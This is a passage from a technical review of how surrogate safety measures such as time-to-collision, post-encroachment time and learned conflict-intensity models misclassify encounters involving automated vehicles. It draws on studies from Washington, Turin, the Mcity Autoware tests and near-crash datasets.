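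Elayan and Kontar searched the Washington data for pedestrians who hesitated, meaning those who were walking faster than 0.5 m/s, slowed down for several frames and then sped up again while a left-turning vehicle was within 15 m. They found 23 cases, 14 near human-driven vehicles and nine near the automated car. These counts cannot be turned into rates because they do not report how many pedestrians met each type of vehicle without hesitating, although nine is a lot for one car. A slowdown of a few frames also lasts less than a second, and some people may have slowed down for reasons unrelated to the vehicle.

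They suggest that the automated car's smooth motion gave pedestrians no visible sign that it would yield, whereas human drivers slowed down more noticeably near the stop line. This is plausible, and it would mean that gentle braking improves TTC but makes it harder for pedestrians to tell what the car will do. But the paper contradicts itself on the timing. Human drivers often slowed down earlier according to its discussion of hesitation, but the automated car did according to its analysis of braking.

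They also found 15 cases in which the automated car entered a crosswalk while someone was still crossing. Human drivers did this more often. Entering early is not necessarily dangerous, since a pedestrian who has reached the far lane is well clear of a car that passes behind. But Elayan and Kontar point out that right-of-way laws generally require drivers to wait until people have left the crosswalk, so the car in the stopping example could be breaking the law even though it had room to stop. If researchers lowered the PET threshold for automated vehicles to reflect their quick reactions, they would no longer count such encounters as conflicts and would have to count failures to yield separately.

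Pedestrians can also lower PET themselves. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) tested external vehicle displays that communicate with pedestrians, using a virtual-reality experiment on a multi-lane street. PET in the first lane was shorter when vehicles in either or both lanes had displays than when none did. Combining two message styles could shorten it further. The mean was 1.21 s in one such combination, compared with 1.61 s when both lanes used the same style. If the displays made people more willing to step out, PET fell because of the pedestrians' decisions, not faster vehicle reactions. A fast reaction might still protect these pedestrians, but a lower PET threshold would hide the change in their behaviour.

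### A shuttle at a crosswalk in Turin

For *Evaluating unsignalized crosswalk safety in the age of autonomous vehicles*, Avignone, Bassani and colleagues (2025) filmed a crosswalk without signals near a hospital, where two Level 4 shuttles were being tested in ordinary traffic without passengers. They recorded only the lane the shuttles used, for three hours on each of eight afternoons. They analysed 33 pedestrian encounters with a shuttle and 135 with a human-driven vehicle.

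Unlike the Washington study, the Turin study used the usual definitions of TTC and PET, and it represented each vehicle as a rectangle. A minimum TTC below 1.5 s counted as a serious conflict, one from 1.5 to 3 s as a slight conflict, and a PET of 3 s or less also counted as a conflict. The thresholds came from earlier research and were the same for shuttles and human drivers.

| Measure | Vehicle | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
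|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC | Human-driven | 2.89 s | 0.33 s | 7.95 s |
| Minimum TTC | Shuttle | 3.66 s | 1.82 s | 11.20 s |
| PET | Human-driven | 2.00 s | 0.65 s | 5.44 s |
| PET | Shuttle | 7.65 s | 4.18 s | 22.30 s |

The shuttles had no serious conflicts in 33 encounters, but with so small a sample the true share could still be as high as about 9%. They always yielded, while human drivers failed to yield in 20% of cases. Minimum TTC did not differ significantly between the shuttles and human drivers. PET did, and nearly all the shuttles' values were higher than nearly all the human drivers'.

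At these thresholds, the shuttles' PET values produced no false alarms, because none was below 3 s. With the 5 s threshold from Washington, at least one encounter would have counted as a conflict even though the shuttle had waited more than 4 s. Some shuttle encounters did count as slight conflicts by TTC, including one with a minimum TTC of 2.15 s. If that shuttle was travelling at 3 m/s, very gentle braking of 0.7 m/s² would have stopped it before it reached the pedestrian. A car with the same TTC at 10 m/s would have needed 2.3 m/s².

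The human drivers' PET values are a stronger example of misclassification. Their average was 2.0 s, which is below the 3 s threshold for a conflict, although four out of five drivers had yielded. If a driver stops 3 m short of a pedestrian's path, waits until the pedestrian has left it and then accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the car reaches the path 2.0 s later. This counts as a conflict even though the driver has done nothing wrong and the pedestrian is walking away.

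### The effect of the shuttles' low speed

Avignone and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the low speed, gentle acceleration and gentle braking that the shuttles' supplier set for the trial. The shuttles also waited for pedestrians to finish crossing, while human drivers tended to drive off as soon as their own lane was clear.

These settings can account for most of the difference in PET. Suppose a shuttle stops at the same distance of 3 m but waits while the pedestrian walks another 3.5 m to the far kerb at 1.3 m/s, which takes 2.7 s. If it then accelerates at 0.5 m/s², it takes another 3.5 s to reach the pedestrian's path. The PET is 6.2 s, about three times that of the human driver. This PET does not depend on reaction time, so a bus driver following the same instructions would produce the same value.

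Low speed raises TTC in the same way. From 10 m away, a vehicle travelling at 3 m/s has a TTC of 3.3 s to a pedestrian standing in its path, while one travelling at 8 m/s has a TTC of 1.25 s. The shuttles may therefore have been safer than the cars around them, but the study cannot separate the effect of automation from that of low speed. Comparing the shuttles with human drivers who approached at similar speeds could have separated the two.

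Pedestrians seemed more at ease with the shuttles than with human drivers. They stopped for longer than one second in 12% of encounters with a shuttle and 24% of those with a human-driven vehicle. Avignone and colleagues conclude that the shuttles' predictability made people more confident, but the 12% represents only four encounters, so the difference could be due to chance. Some pedestrians also stopped because a driver did not yield, not because they were unsure what the driver would do. An advertising campaign had also told people in the neighbourhood about the shuttles, which may have made them more confident.

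A second paper, *Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians* (Avignone, Bassani and colleagues), reports the same 168 encounters more briefly, so it does not independently confirm the results. The researchers checked their camera measurements against the shuttle's sensors and found an average speed error of 0.92 km/h. At 3 m/s this is about 9%, too little to push the shuttles' lowest TTC below 1.5 s. However, they averaged positions over one second, which blurs the start of any sudden braking.

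Avignone and colleagues consider the shuttles overly cautious and recommend adjusting them to hold up traffic less. If a shuttle set off as soon as its lane was clear and accelerated like the human driver in the example, its PET would be 2.0 s. The encounter would count as a conflict under the 3 s threshold, even though the shuttle's sensors and reaction time had not changed.

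## The Mcity driving test: cautious scores and a high crash rate

The Turin shuttles kept wide margins, but 33 ordinary encounters at one crosswalk cannot show how they would cope with a pedestrian who ran into the road. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an automated driving system in both routine and dangerous situations. The system was mostly rated cautious in the skills it passed, but in simulated traffic it crashed about 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

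The system tested was Autoware.Universe, open-source software for Level 4 driving. Most testing took place in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has traffic lights, roundabouts and streets like those of a small town.

### Fourteen driving skills

The skills test resembles a driving test for people. It covers 14 skills, such as following a car, turning left across oncoming traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. The researchers generated 33 to 99 cases for each skill, 783 in all. The cases for a skill differed mainly in the other road user's distance and speed. The researchers ran each case three times, and Autoware failed a skill if any run included a collision.

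The test's designers graded most cases by how hard a vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared the required braking with recordings of human drivers. In a cut-in, for example, a case was low-risk if it required braking at 0.27 to 1.96 m/s², medium-risk up to 4.41 m/s² and high-risk up to 7.06 m/s². They left out easier cases and those in which no vehicle could have avoided the crash.

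The simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the failures cannot be due to poor sensors. The other road users followed a fixed plan and did not react to Autoware.

If a vehicle passes every case, the researchers certify the skill at 95% confidence. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the method, assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The results give some reason to doubt this assumption. In one case, where another vehicle turned right into Autoware's path, Autoware braked and avoided a crash in two runs but did not brake in the third, although the starting conditions were almost identical.

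### How the test grades caution

Each run without a collision receives one of five grades, usually one for the approach and one for what happens after the other road user has cleared the shared spot. The main cut-offs are:

| Measure | Aggressive | Assertive | Normal | Conservative | Ultra-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized minimum TTC | 1.5 or more | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | below −0.5 |
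| Clearance | below 0.5 m | 0.5–3 m | 3–8 m | 8–15 m | above 15 m |
| PET | below 1 s | 1–1.5 s | 1.5–2 s | 2–5 s | 5 s or more |

Clearance is the shortest distance between the vehicle and the shared spot while the other road user is in it. The researchers chose some of its cut-offs themselves, but the upper ones are consistent with US guidance that drivers should yield 6.1 to 15.2 m before a crosswalk between intersections.

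The PET cut-offs come from earlier work on human drivers, which an earlier section describes. Liu and colleagues cite one study that treated a PET below 1 s as a serious conflict and above 2 s as normal, and another that used 1.5 s as the critical value. The 5 s cut-off is the default in SSAM, which discards encounters above it, but this test grades them as excessively cautious.

The normal range is only half a second wide, and a "conservative" PET is not necessarily more cautious than human driving. In the Waymo data, pairs of human drivers at all-way stops had an average PET of about 4 s.

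Normalized minimum TTC compares the lowest TTC in a run with what prompt and delayed braking would have produced:

normalized minimum TTC = (ln T₀ − ln T) ÷ (ln T₀ − ln T₁.₅)

T is the lowest TTC that actually occurred, and ln is the natural logarithm. T₀ is what the lowest TTC would have been if the vehicle had started braking immediately, and T₁.₅ is what it would have been if the vehicle had waited 1.5 s. For most skills, both are calculated for a vehicle that brakes to keep a clearance of 4 m.

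Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk 20 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s, the speed at which Autoware approached crosswalks. If the vehicle starts braking immediately, a steady 0.78 m/s² stops it 4 m short, and TTC never falls below 3.2 s. If it waits 1.5 s, only 12.5 m remain. It then needs 1.47 m/s², and TTC falls to 2.33 s. If the lowest TTC in the actual run was 2.6 s, the score is:

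(ln 3.2 − ln 2.6) ÷ (ln 3.2 − ln 2.33) ≈ 0.66

This is normal because it lies between the two reference responses. A minimum TTC of 2.0 s would score 1.49, which is assertive and almost aggressive. But if the pedestrian had stepped out only 14 m ahead, the same 2.0 s would score 0.35 and count as normal, because the vehicle would have started with less room. A fixed threshold of 1.5 s would treat both encounters as safe.

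The 1.5 s in this formula is a reaction time, not the usual TTC threshold. It is how long a driver takes to react to an unexpected event, while drivers who expect to brake take about 0.7 s. The researchers also use these two values to label Autoware's reactions as fast (below 0.7 s), good (0.7 to 1.5 s) or slow (above 1.5 s), but the labels do not affect the grades.

A reference of 1.5 s may be too lenient. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* found that drivers took about 1.1 s on average to respond to an unexpected object. Using 1.1 s in the 20 m example would reclassify a lowest TTC of 2.4 s from normal to assertive. Waymo's *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022) argues against using any fixed response time, because people's responses depend on the situation.

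When the measures give different grades, the run gets the worst one. Judging by the published percentages, "worst" seems to mean furthest from normal, with aggressive and assertive results taking priority. In the cut-in test, for example, Autoware kept a normal share of the original gap in 36 of 108 runs, but only two runs were graded normal overall, mostly because the TTC score was ultra-conservative. The rule makes Autoware look more cautious overall than it does on some individual measures.

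### The six skills Autoware passed

Autoware passed the tests for cut-ins, car-following, vehicles encroaching from the next lane, pedestrians at a crosswalk, stopped vehicles partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. Most of its grades on these tests were conservative or ultra-conservative. The exceptions were traffic lights, where its stop-or-go decisions were always normal, and encroaching vehicles, where it was aggressive in 51% of runs.

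Autoware's following distance was the clearest sign of its caution. The test treats a time headway of 0.9 to 2.2 s as normal, a range based on human driving and adaptive cruise control settings. Autoware's shortest headway at a steady speed was 5.5 s, and the median was 8.5 s, or about 68 m at 8 m/s.

At the crosswalk, PET was conservative or ultra-conservative in 140 of 150 runs, including 37 that had no PET because Autoware had not entered the crosswalk before the test ended. But in six runs, Autoware entered less than 1 s after the pedestrian left. In one of these, its clearance of 4.48 m was normal, but its PET of 0.6 s made the grade for the second phase aggressive.

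Some of the normal grades are doubtful too. When a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, Autoware drove past without stopping in 84 of 252 runs, sometimes with a gap of only 0.24 m. The grade for this skill depends only on how far away the tested vehicle stops, and these 84 runs are evidently the 33% graded normal.

### Late, absent and weak responses

Autoware failed the other eight skills. The table shows what it did in the runs that ended in a collision:

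| Failed skill | Runs with a collision | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 78 of 99 | Late, and usually too weak |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 109 of 153 | No steering; slowed by more than 1 m/s in only 47 |
| Another vehicle turning left across its path | 165 of 297 | Late in 79, absent in 23, already braking in 63 |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 102 of 222 | Usually within 1.5 s, but very weak |
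| Turning right | 36 of 111 | Already braking, but hard only just before contact |
| Merging into a roundabout | 8 of 120 | Within 0.6 s, but too weak |
| Another vehicle turning right into its path | 6 of 216 | No braking |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 7 of 273 | Already braking, but too weakly |

Autoware's main problem in four skills was responding late or not at all. These skills involved pedestrians away from crosswalks, oncoming vehicles, vehicles turning left, and vehicles turning right. When a vehicle turned left across its path, Autoware often continued at 5 m/s for about 2.3 s, or 11.5 m, before braking. In the 63 collisions where it was already braking, it had almost reached the shared area, or had just entered it, when the other vehicle began to turn.

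In the other four skills, reacting quickly was not enough to prevent collisions. When another vehicle merged into a roundabout, Autoware reacted within 1.5 s in 82 of the 102 collisions, but its average braking was 0.5 m/s² or less in 96 of them. By the braking formula from the section on rules, a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at 4.45 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 s needs a TTC of about 0.9 s if it brakes at 6 m/s², but about 5 s if it brakes at 0.5 m/s². Lowering the TTC threshold based only on Autoware's reaction time would therefore have made it far too low.

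### A simulated town with inattentive drivers

The skills test cannot measure how often dangerous situations would arise, so the researchers also had Autoware drive laps of the simulated town among other traffic. Each simulated human driver had a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, traffic light or sign for a while, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study. The researchers adjusted these chances until the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records.

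At that rate, a vehicle as safe as a human driver would crash about once in 333,000 miles. To avoid simulating so many uneventful miles, the researchers identified the vehicle most likely to endanger Autoware at each moment and made its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. They then corrected for this by giving each lap a weight:

weight = probability in normal traffic ÷ probability in the test

If a driver would normally make a dangerous move once in 100,000 opportunities but does so once in 100 in the test, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. A crash's full weight is the product of these ratios over the whole lap. This weighting keeps the added danger from inflating the crash rate, but it does not correct errors in the model of normal traffic. If real drivers overlooked other vehicles twice as often as the simulated ones, Autoware's estimated crash rate would probably be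 too low.

After about 3,500 laps, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 332 miles. The simulation counts impacts below 5 mph (8 km/h), many of which would never be recorded as crashes, so the ratio of 1,000 to 1 may be too high. But minor collisions could hardly explain all of a difference this large.

Other drivers were at fault in some of the crashes. When Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout, it did not slow down for a vehicle that was clearly about to pull out, and responded only after that vehicle was in its path. Autoware could have avoided some of these crashes by anticipating them.

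The crash rate leaves out some failures caused by caution, because Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which Autoware got stuck. When a vehicle edged into a small roundabout, for example, Autoware sometimes tried to plan a path around it and then did not move. The developers fixed this error after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped at a green light for a vehicle facing a red one, and blocked the traffic behind it.

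### Wide margins do not show how a system handles rare dangers

Autoware handled routine pedestrian encounters better than unexpected ones. It approached at 5 m/s in both pedestrian tests. At a crosswalk, it began braking within 1.5 s and had no collisions in 150 runs. Away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs, including 21 of the 27 low-risk ones. A researcher who measured TTC and PET only at crosswalks would have judged the vehicle cautious and missed these collisions.

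The same contrast appears within the left-turn test, where 165 runs ended in a crash but 131 of the other 132 had an ultra-conservative TTC score. In all the successful runs, Autoware was already slowing down when the other vehicle began to turn, so the high scores do not show that it could respond to a turn it had not anticipated.

Part of the explanation is that Autoware did not adjust its braking enough to match the danger. In the cut-in test, its average braking was always between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², although the required braking ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s², so it braked too hard in easy cases and too weakly in hard ones. When it merged into a roundabout, it typically braked at about 2.5 m/s² in runs that needed less than 1.9 m/s². In the runs that ended in a collision, the required braking was at least 3.4 m/s², but its average braking never exceeded 3.0 m/s².

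Ordinary driving reveals such weaknesses slowly. Even at 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, a 100-mile drive has a 74% chance of being crash-free. An observer would mostly record long headways and slow, careful starts.

The crash rate and the grades may not come from exactly the same software. The crash rate, number of laps and computing time are identical in the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study, but the skills results differ. Autoware passed six skills in each version, but in 2025 it failed the cut-in and lane-encroachment tests and passed two others that it failed in 2026. The researchers apparently repeated the skills test without repeating the laps. The contrast between cautious scores and a high crash rate also appears in the 2025 version, where the average minimum TTC ranged from 1.92 to 5.65 s in the skills that Autoware passed and for which TTC was relevant, all above the usual threshold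 of 1.5 s.

### One open-source system, mostly in simulation

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. Its crash rate therefore can't be used to estimate the crash rates of those systems, which a later section compares with human crash records. The skills test was also artificial in one important way, because the simulated vehicle kept to its fixed course and hit Autoware in some cases where a human driver might have braked.

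In a small trial on the real Mcity track, a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten cases in two skills that Autoware had failed: responding to a vehicle turning left across its path and to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The other road users were dummies on low robotic platforms that a car could drive over safely. Ten successes are encouraging but still consistent with a failure rate of about 26%. An opinion article in The Hill reports that Mcity has also put a range of commercial systems through its skills test and found several deficiencies that required software changes.

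Autoware also drove a real Lincoln around the track among simulated vehicles. It crashed again, in one case with a vehicle that ran a red light. The researchers gave Autoware the positions of the other vehicles directly, so this test also left out detection errors. Such errors could make the real crash rate higher.

### Human norms as a test of predictability

Human norms are useful for judging whether other people can predict what a vehicle will do. Liu and colleagues write that near misses can make other road users hesitate, while braking earlier or harder than drivers expect can lead to rear-end crashes. The driver behind bases those expectations mainly on how other humans drive.

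By this standard, some of Autoware's behaviour was easy to predict. After a cut-in, it took 13.9 to 15.3 s to return to 90% of its earlier speed, within the 8 to 16 s that human drivers take to return to normal following. When the car ahead moved off, Autoware followed 1.9 to 2.9 s later, slightly slower than the normal range of 0.8 to 2.0 s. A headway of more than 5 s is less predictable and may encourage other drivers to cut in.

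Two of the roundabout cases show how unexpected caution can cause a crash. Autoware went ahead of a merging vehicle, then braked almost to a stop just past the point where their paths met. The other vehicle hit it from behind in all six runs. A real driver behind Autoware might have braked, but would have had little reason to expect it to stop there. Ratings based on average braking ranged from aggressive to ultra-conservative across these runs, so they did not consistently identify the problem.

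To judge predictability, researchers need norms from the same kind of encounter, but the cut-offs for the PET grades come from studies of conflicts at different places. An automated vehicle that enters an all-way stop 1.8 s after another car has left the shared spot would receive a normal grade, but it could still surprise the people waiting if drivers there usually leave a gap of about 4 s.

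## Replacing fixed thresholds with measures learned from traffic

Researchers can learn what is normal in each situation from recordings of everyday traffic, instead of applying one cut-off everywhere. Jiao and colleagues' model predicts how far apart road users usually stay at given speeds and angles. An encounter gets a higher score the further the distance between road users falls below that norm.

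The model needs no crash records for training. Jiao's doctoral dissertation, *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, argues that encounters without a collision provide more information about risk than collisions do. It also argues for a continuous measure of risk, because no hard boundary separates conflicts from safe interactions.

### Learning how much distance is normal

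Jiao and colleagues' 2024 method describes each moment of an encounter by its context, which includes the speeds and lengths of both vehicles, their relative speed, the acceleration of one of them, the angle between their headings, and the direction from one vehicle to the other. Because direction is an input, the model can learn that drivers accept a car 2 m to their side but not 2 m ahead.

Few moments in traffic have exactly the same context, so the method uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical technique that draws on data from similar contexts, to estimate the average and spread of the logarithm of the distance in each context. The method assumes that this logarithm follows a normal distribution, which earlier studies found to fit the gaps between road users well.

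They trained the model on lane changes in highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. The training data contained about 555,000 recorded moments.

### From distance to a score

Let F be the share of encounters in the same context in which the road users are closer together than in the one being scored. The score, which Jiao and colleagues call conflict intensity, is:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − F)

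The chance that one ordinary encounter has a longer distance is 1 − F, and the chance that n encounters all do is (1 − F)ⁿ. The formula gives the n at which (1 − F)ⁿ is 50%.

Suppose two cars travel at 15 m/s, one behind the other, and drivers in this context keep a median distance of 20 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm. If the second car is 8 m behind, it is (ln 20 − ln 8) ÷ 0.5 = 1.83 standard deviations below the average. In a normal distribution, 3.3% of values are lower than that, so n is about 20. Other distances give these scores:

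| Distance | Share of encounters that are closer | Intensity n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 50% | 1 |
| 10 m | 8.3% | 8 |
| 8 m | 3.3% | 20 |
| 5 m | 0.28% | 249 |

The last row is the tailgating example from the first section, where TTC is infinite because the speeds are equal. In a slow queue where drivers keep a median distance of 5 m, the same 5 m would score only 1.

Counting conflicts still requires choosing a threshold for n. Jiao and colleagues arrived at 17, which marks the closest 4% of distances in any context, or those below 8.3 m in this example. They describe an intensity of n as occurring once in n encounters, but by their formula it is rarer, and a threshold of 17 corresponds to one encounter in 25.

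### Sixty-six near-crashes

Jiao and colleagues tested the method on near-crashes from the 100-Car study, which recorded drivers in the United States in the early 2000s. They could reconstruct the paths of both vehicles from the sensor data in 169 near-crashes and 11 crashes. They selected 66 near-crashes that lasted at least six seconds and began without hard braking. They counted a warning in the first three seconds as a false alarm and a warning in the three seconds before the closest approach as a detection.

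They compared the learned measure with TTC, required deceleration and the proportion of stopping distance, which is the gap divided by the distance the follower needs to stop. For each measure they used the threshold that performed best on these events:

| Measure | Best threshold | Near-crashes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned measure | n = 17 | 63 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| TTC | 4.2 s | 62 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
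| Required deceleration | 0.45 m/s² | 61 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Proportion of stopping distance | 0.52 | 38 of 66 | 17 of 66 |

The learned measure detected one more near-crash than TTC but also raised three false alarms, and it typically warned later. A model trained on German motorways worked on American near-crashes from more than 15 years earlier, which is impressive, but these results give no reason to prefer it to TTC. The test favoured TTC, because 64 of the 66 near-crashes involved a vehicle directly ahead or behind. The best TTC threshold was also nearly three times the usual 1.5 s and close to the 4 s that designers of collision warnings have used.

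In one near-crash, a car merged into the lane ahead and the driver behind had to brake. The learned measure never issued a warning, because it accounted for the driver's braking and treated the danger as averted. That is reasonable for a warning system, but a researcher counting close calls would want to include this one. By this measure, an automated vehicle that often needed emergency braking could look safer than it was.

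The researchers then applied both measures to 13,364 lane changes in highD. They counted 750 conflicts lasting at least one second. Both measures identified 67 of them, TTC alone identified 18, and the learned measure alone identified 665. TTC misses many close lane changes because it is infinite unless the vehicles are on a collision course.

However, the recordings do not show which lane changes were dangerous, so the 665 could be false alarms or conflicts that TTC missed. In traffic like the training data, a threshold of 17 marks the closest 4% of distances as conflicts, even if everyone drives safely.

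### The generalised surrogate safety measure

Jiao and colleagues first released the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) in 2025. It still compares a distance with the distribution of distances typical of its context, but a neural network estimates that distribution. The context can also include conditions such as weather and lighting.

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, tested GSSM on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes, up from 66 in the earlier test. A basic version, which used only the vehicles' motion at each instant, gave a median of 2.6 s to prevent a collision. By the braking formula in the section on rules, that is enough time for a driver who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² to avoid a crash at closing speeds of up to about 13 m/s (48 km/h).

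The basic version of GSSM had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous events that trigger a warning. GSSM was more accurate and warned earlier than the existing measures in rear-end, merging and turning encounters, and it improved further with more information about the context.

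### Unusual distances and dangerous ones

Another group has compared GSSM with TTC and predicted PET. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, used 180 crashes and near-crashes from the 100-Car study, together with 129 safe sequences. They also used crashes from SHRP2, a larger study of American drivers. The table shows the best precision each measure achieved while detecting at least 90% of dangerous events, and the longest average warning time it achieved with a precision of at least 90%:

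| Measure | Precision, 100-Car | Warning time, 100-Car | Precision, SHRP2 | Warning time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 65.4% | 3.29 s | 0% | 1.83 s |
| Predicted PET | 98.1% | 2.94 s | 75.6% | 0.75 s |
| GSSM | 97.2% | 3.49 s | 93.7% | 2.63 s |
| New measure by Li and colleagues | 99.4% | 4.32 s | 93.7% | 5.96 s |

On the 100-Car events, GSSM was about as precise as predicted PET and warned half a second earlier. Its advantage was much larger on the SHRP2 crashes. The 0% for TTC probably means that no threshold detected 90% of the crashes, because in many of them TTC stayed infinite until it was too late.

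These precision figures would be far lower in ordinary traffic, where dangerous encounters are rarer. At 97.2% precision, GSSM gives a false alarm in roughly 4% of the safe 100-Car sequences. If one encounter in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one warning in 40 would be correct at that false alarm rate. Li and colleagues also excluded safe sequences with braking harder than 1.5 m/s², which probably made the test easier for every measure.

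Li and colleagues object that an unusual distance is not necessarily dangerous, and that arrangements of vehicles that occur every day can be hazardous. They therefore trained their measure on pairs of moments where they could assume that one was riskier than the other. For instance, they treated a moment just before a crash as riskier than an earlier moment in the same encounter, and a moment from a near-crash as riskier than one from ordinary driving.

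Li and colleagues also retrained GSSM on pairs of earlier and later moments. This increased its average warning time from only 3.49 to 3.54 s and its precision from only 97.16% to 97.35%. They think the gain was small partly because GSSM had already learned much of what matters for risk. Their own measure did better, but it requires records of crashes and near-crashes, which are scarce for automated vehicles. Its 5.96 s of warning also has a possible drawback, since a warning that comes too early may distract the driver.

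### GSSM for automated vehicles in Washington

Elayan and Kontar's 2025 study of left turns in Washington applied fixed TTC and PET thresholds to both automated and human-driven vehicles. In *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026), they instead use a variant of GSSM. They repeat their argument that a short TTC does not necessarily mean danger for an automated vehicle.

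Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the intensity n, so an n of 20 becomes 1.3 and an n of 249 becomes 2.4. They describe any score above 0 as elevated risk, but 0 corresponds to the median distance, so half of all ordinary encounters would be above it. For near-conflicts they use a cut-off of 1.85, or an n of about 71, based on extreme value theory. This cut-off marks roughly the closest 1% of distances, compared with 4% in the 2024 method.

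The researchers chose a cut-off of 1.85 because it was the 97th percentile of the scores. About 3% of any set of scores exceeds its 97th percentile, so that share is not evidence of how dangerous the vehicles were. To judge safety, the researchers would have to apply the same cut-off to another group of vehicles, such as human-driven ones on the same streets.

The model's distance predictions had a mean error of 6.4 m, nearly the width of two traffic lanes. In the example with a median of 20 m, a distance of 10 m has an intensity of 8. Overestimating the median by 6.4 m would raise the intensity to 26, above the 2024 threshold of 17, while underestimating it by the same amount would lower the intensity to about 2.

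But the 6.4 m includes real differences between encounters as well as the model's mistakes. Drivers in the same context keep different distances, so even a perfect model would have a mean error of 8.7 m in this example. The near-conflict cut-off depends on the shortest distances, so a better check would be whether about 1% of observed distances were shorter than the model's estimate for the closest 1%.

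The sample is very small. It combines the automated car's left turns from the 2025 study with 21 Level 2 vehicles that stayed in one lane on half a kilometre of freeway. In the main result, 43 recorded moments, or 0.23% of the total, had a combination of safety, efficiency and smooth interaction such that no other moment was better on all three. That implies about 18,700 moments, or roughly half an hour of driving at ten moments per second.

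Elayan and Kontar scored only road users within the range and viewing angles of Tesla's cameras. They used these limits as a standard reference, although the sensors on the recorded cars were not identical. They did not compare the scores with crashes, near-crashes or anyone's judgement of danger. Their study shows that researchers can calculate a learned measure for automated vehicles, but they did not test whether it misclassifies fewer encounters than TTC or PET.

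### Whose driving counts as normal?

A measure learned from human drivers adapts to speed and direction, but it still treats human spacing as normal. Suppose an automated vehicle follows 8 m behind another at 15 m/s, the distance given by the first set of settings Morando and colleagues simulated. If human drivers keep a median distance of 20 m, the vehicle has an intensity of 20 and counts as in conflict for as long as it follows. Whether it is really in danger depends on how fast it reacts and how hard the vehicle ahead might brake.

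A measure based on distance can also understate risk. Autoware, the system in the Mcity test, followed at long distances but often hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. The measure would rate its following as very safe, and the risk score for an encounter with a pedestrian would rise only once the vehicle and pedestrian were unusually close. Neither score would indicate beforehand that the system would respond late.

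The framework allows the measure to be retrained for each type of vehicle, or to take vehicle type as another input. Elayan and Kontar have already partly done this. Every pair of road users in their analysis included an automated vehicle, so their model apparently learned the distances that these vehicles and the people around them kept.

Retraining corrects the model's estimate of normal driving but doesn't show that such driving is safe. If the model learned from a fleet that always follows at 8 m, the median would be 8 m and the intensity would fall from 20 to 1, although the vehicles drove exactly as before. With the same spread, following would not count as a conflict until the distance fell below 3.3 m. This has the same weakness as lowering the TTC threshold from 1.5 to 0.75 s, because a fleet that always drove too close would be judged against its own behaviour and count as normal.

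A retrained measure would be more useful for detecting when an automated vehicle departs from its usual behaviour. Suppose a vehicle usually keeps a distance of 52 m at 15 m/s, and the logarithm of that distance has a standard deviation of 0.1. Once, it detects a slower car late and the distance shrinks to 40 m. If 40 m is the human median, the human-trained measure gives an intensity of 1, while the retrained one gives about 160. The vehicle is not in immediate danger at 40 m, but an engineer would want to know why it came closer than usual. This 160 is not comparable to a human driver's 160, which could mean tailgating.

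Retraining also requires much more data on automated vehicles than most studies have. Hu and colleagues found 196 cases of a Waymo vehicle following a human driver. Only about eight of these would be among the closest 4%, and two among the closest 1%, before dividing them by speed or road type. With so few close encounters, the threshold depends mostly on the assumption that distances follow a lognormal distribution.

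The recordings would have to identify which vehicles were automated and whether the system or a person was driving. A software update could change the distances a vehicle keeps, so researchers would have to check the model again after each update. They would also need separate data for automated vehicles following human drivers and for human drivers following automated vehicles. In the second case the human has to react, so human spacing remains a sensible norm. They would also need data from some crashes or near-crashes involving automated vehicles to find out whether unusually short distances are dangerous for them.

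### Formulas designed for mixed traffic

Other researchers still use formulas. Hou, Zheng and Liu (2024), in *Enhancing mixed traffic safety assessment*, argue that existing measures do not distinguish well enough between automated and human-driven vehicles. They propose the Weighted Combination of Spacing and Speed Difference Rates (WS²DR), which combines a term for the spacing between vehicles with one for their difference in speed. Including spacing should help detect tailgating at equal speeds, which TTC and required deceleration miss.

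The WS²DR study compared the measure with others both to validate it and to set its threshold. It reports that WS²DR adapted better than either TTC or required deceleration did, both to traffic with one type of vehicle and to mixed traffic, and that it detected levels of risk in a wider range of conditions. This shows that WS²DR responds in situations where the other measures do not. Showing that the additional encounters were dangerous would require an independent standard such as crashes. If the study used TTC to decide what counted as risky, the new threshold would also inherit some of TTC's errors.

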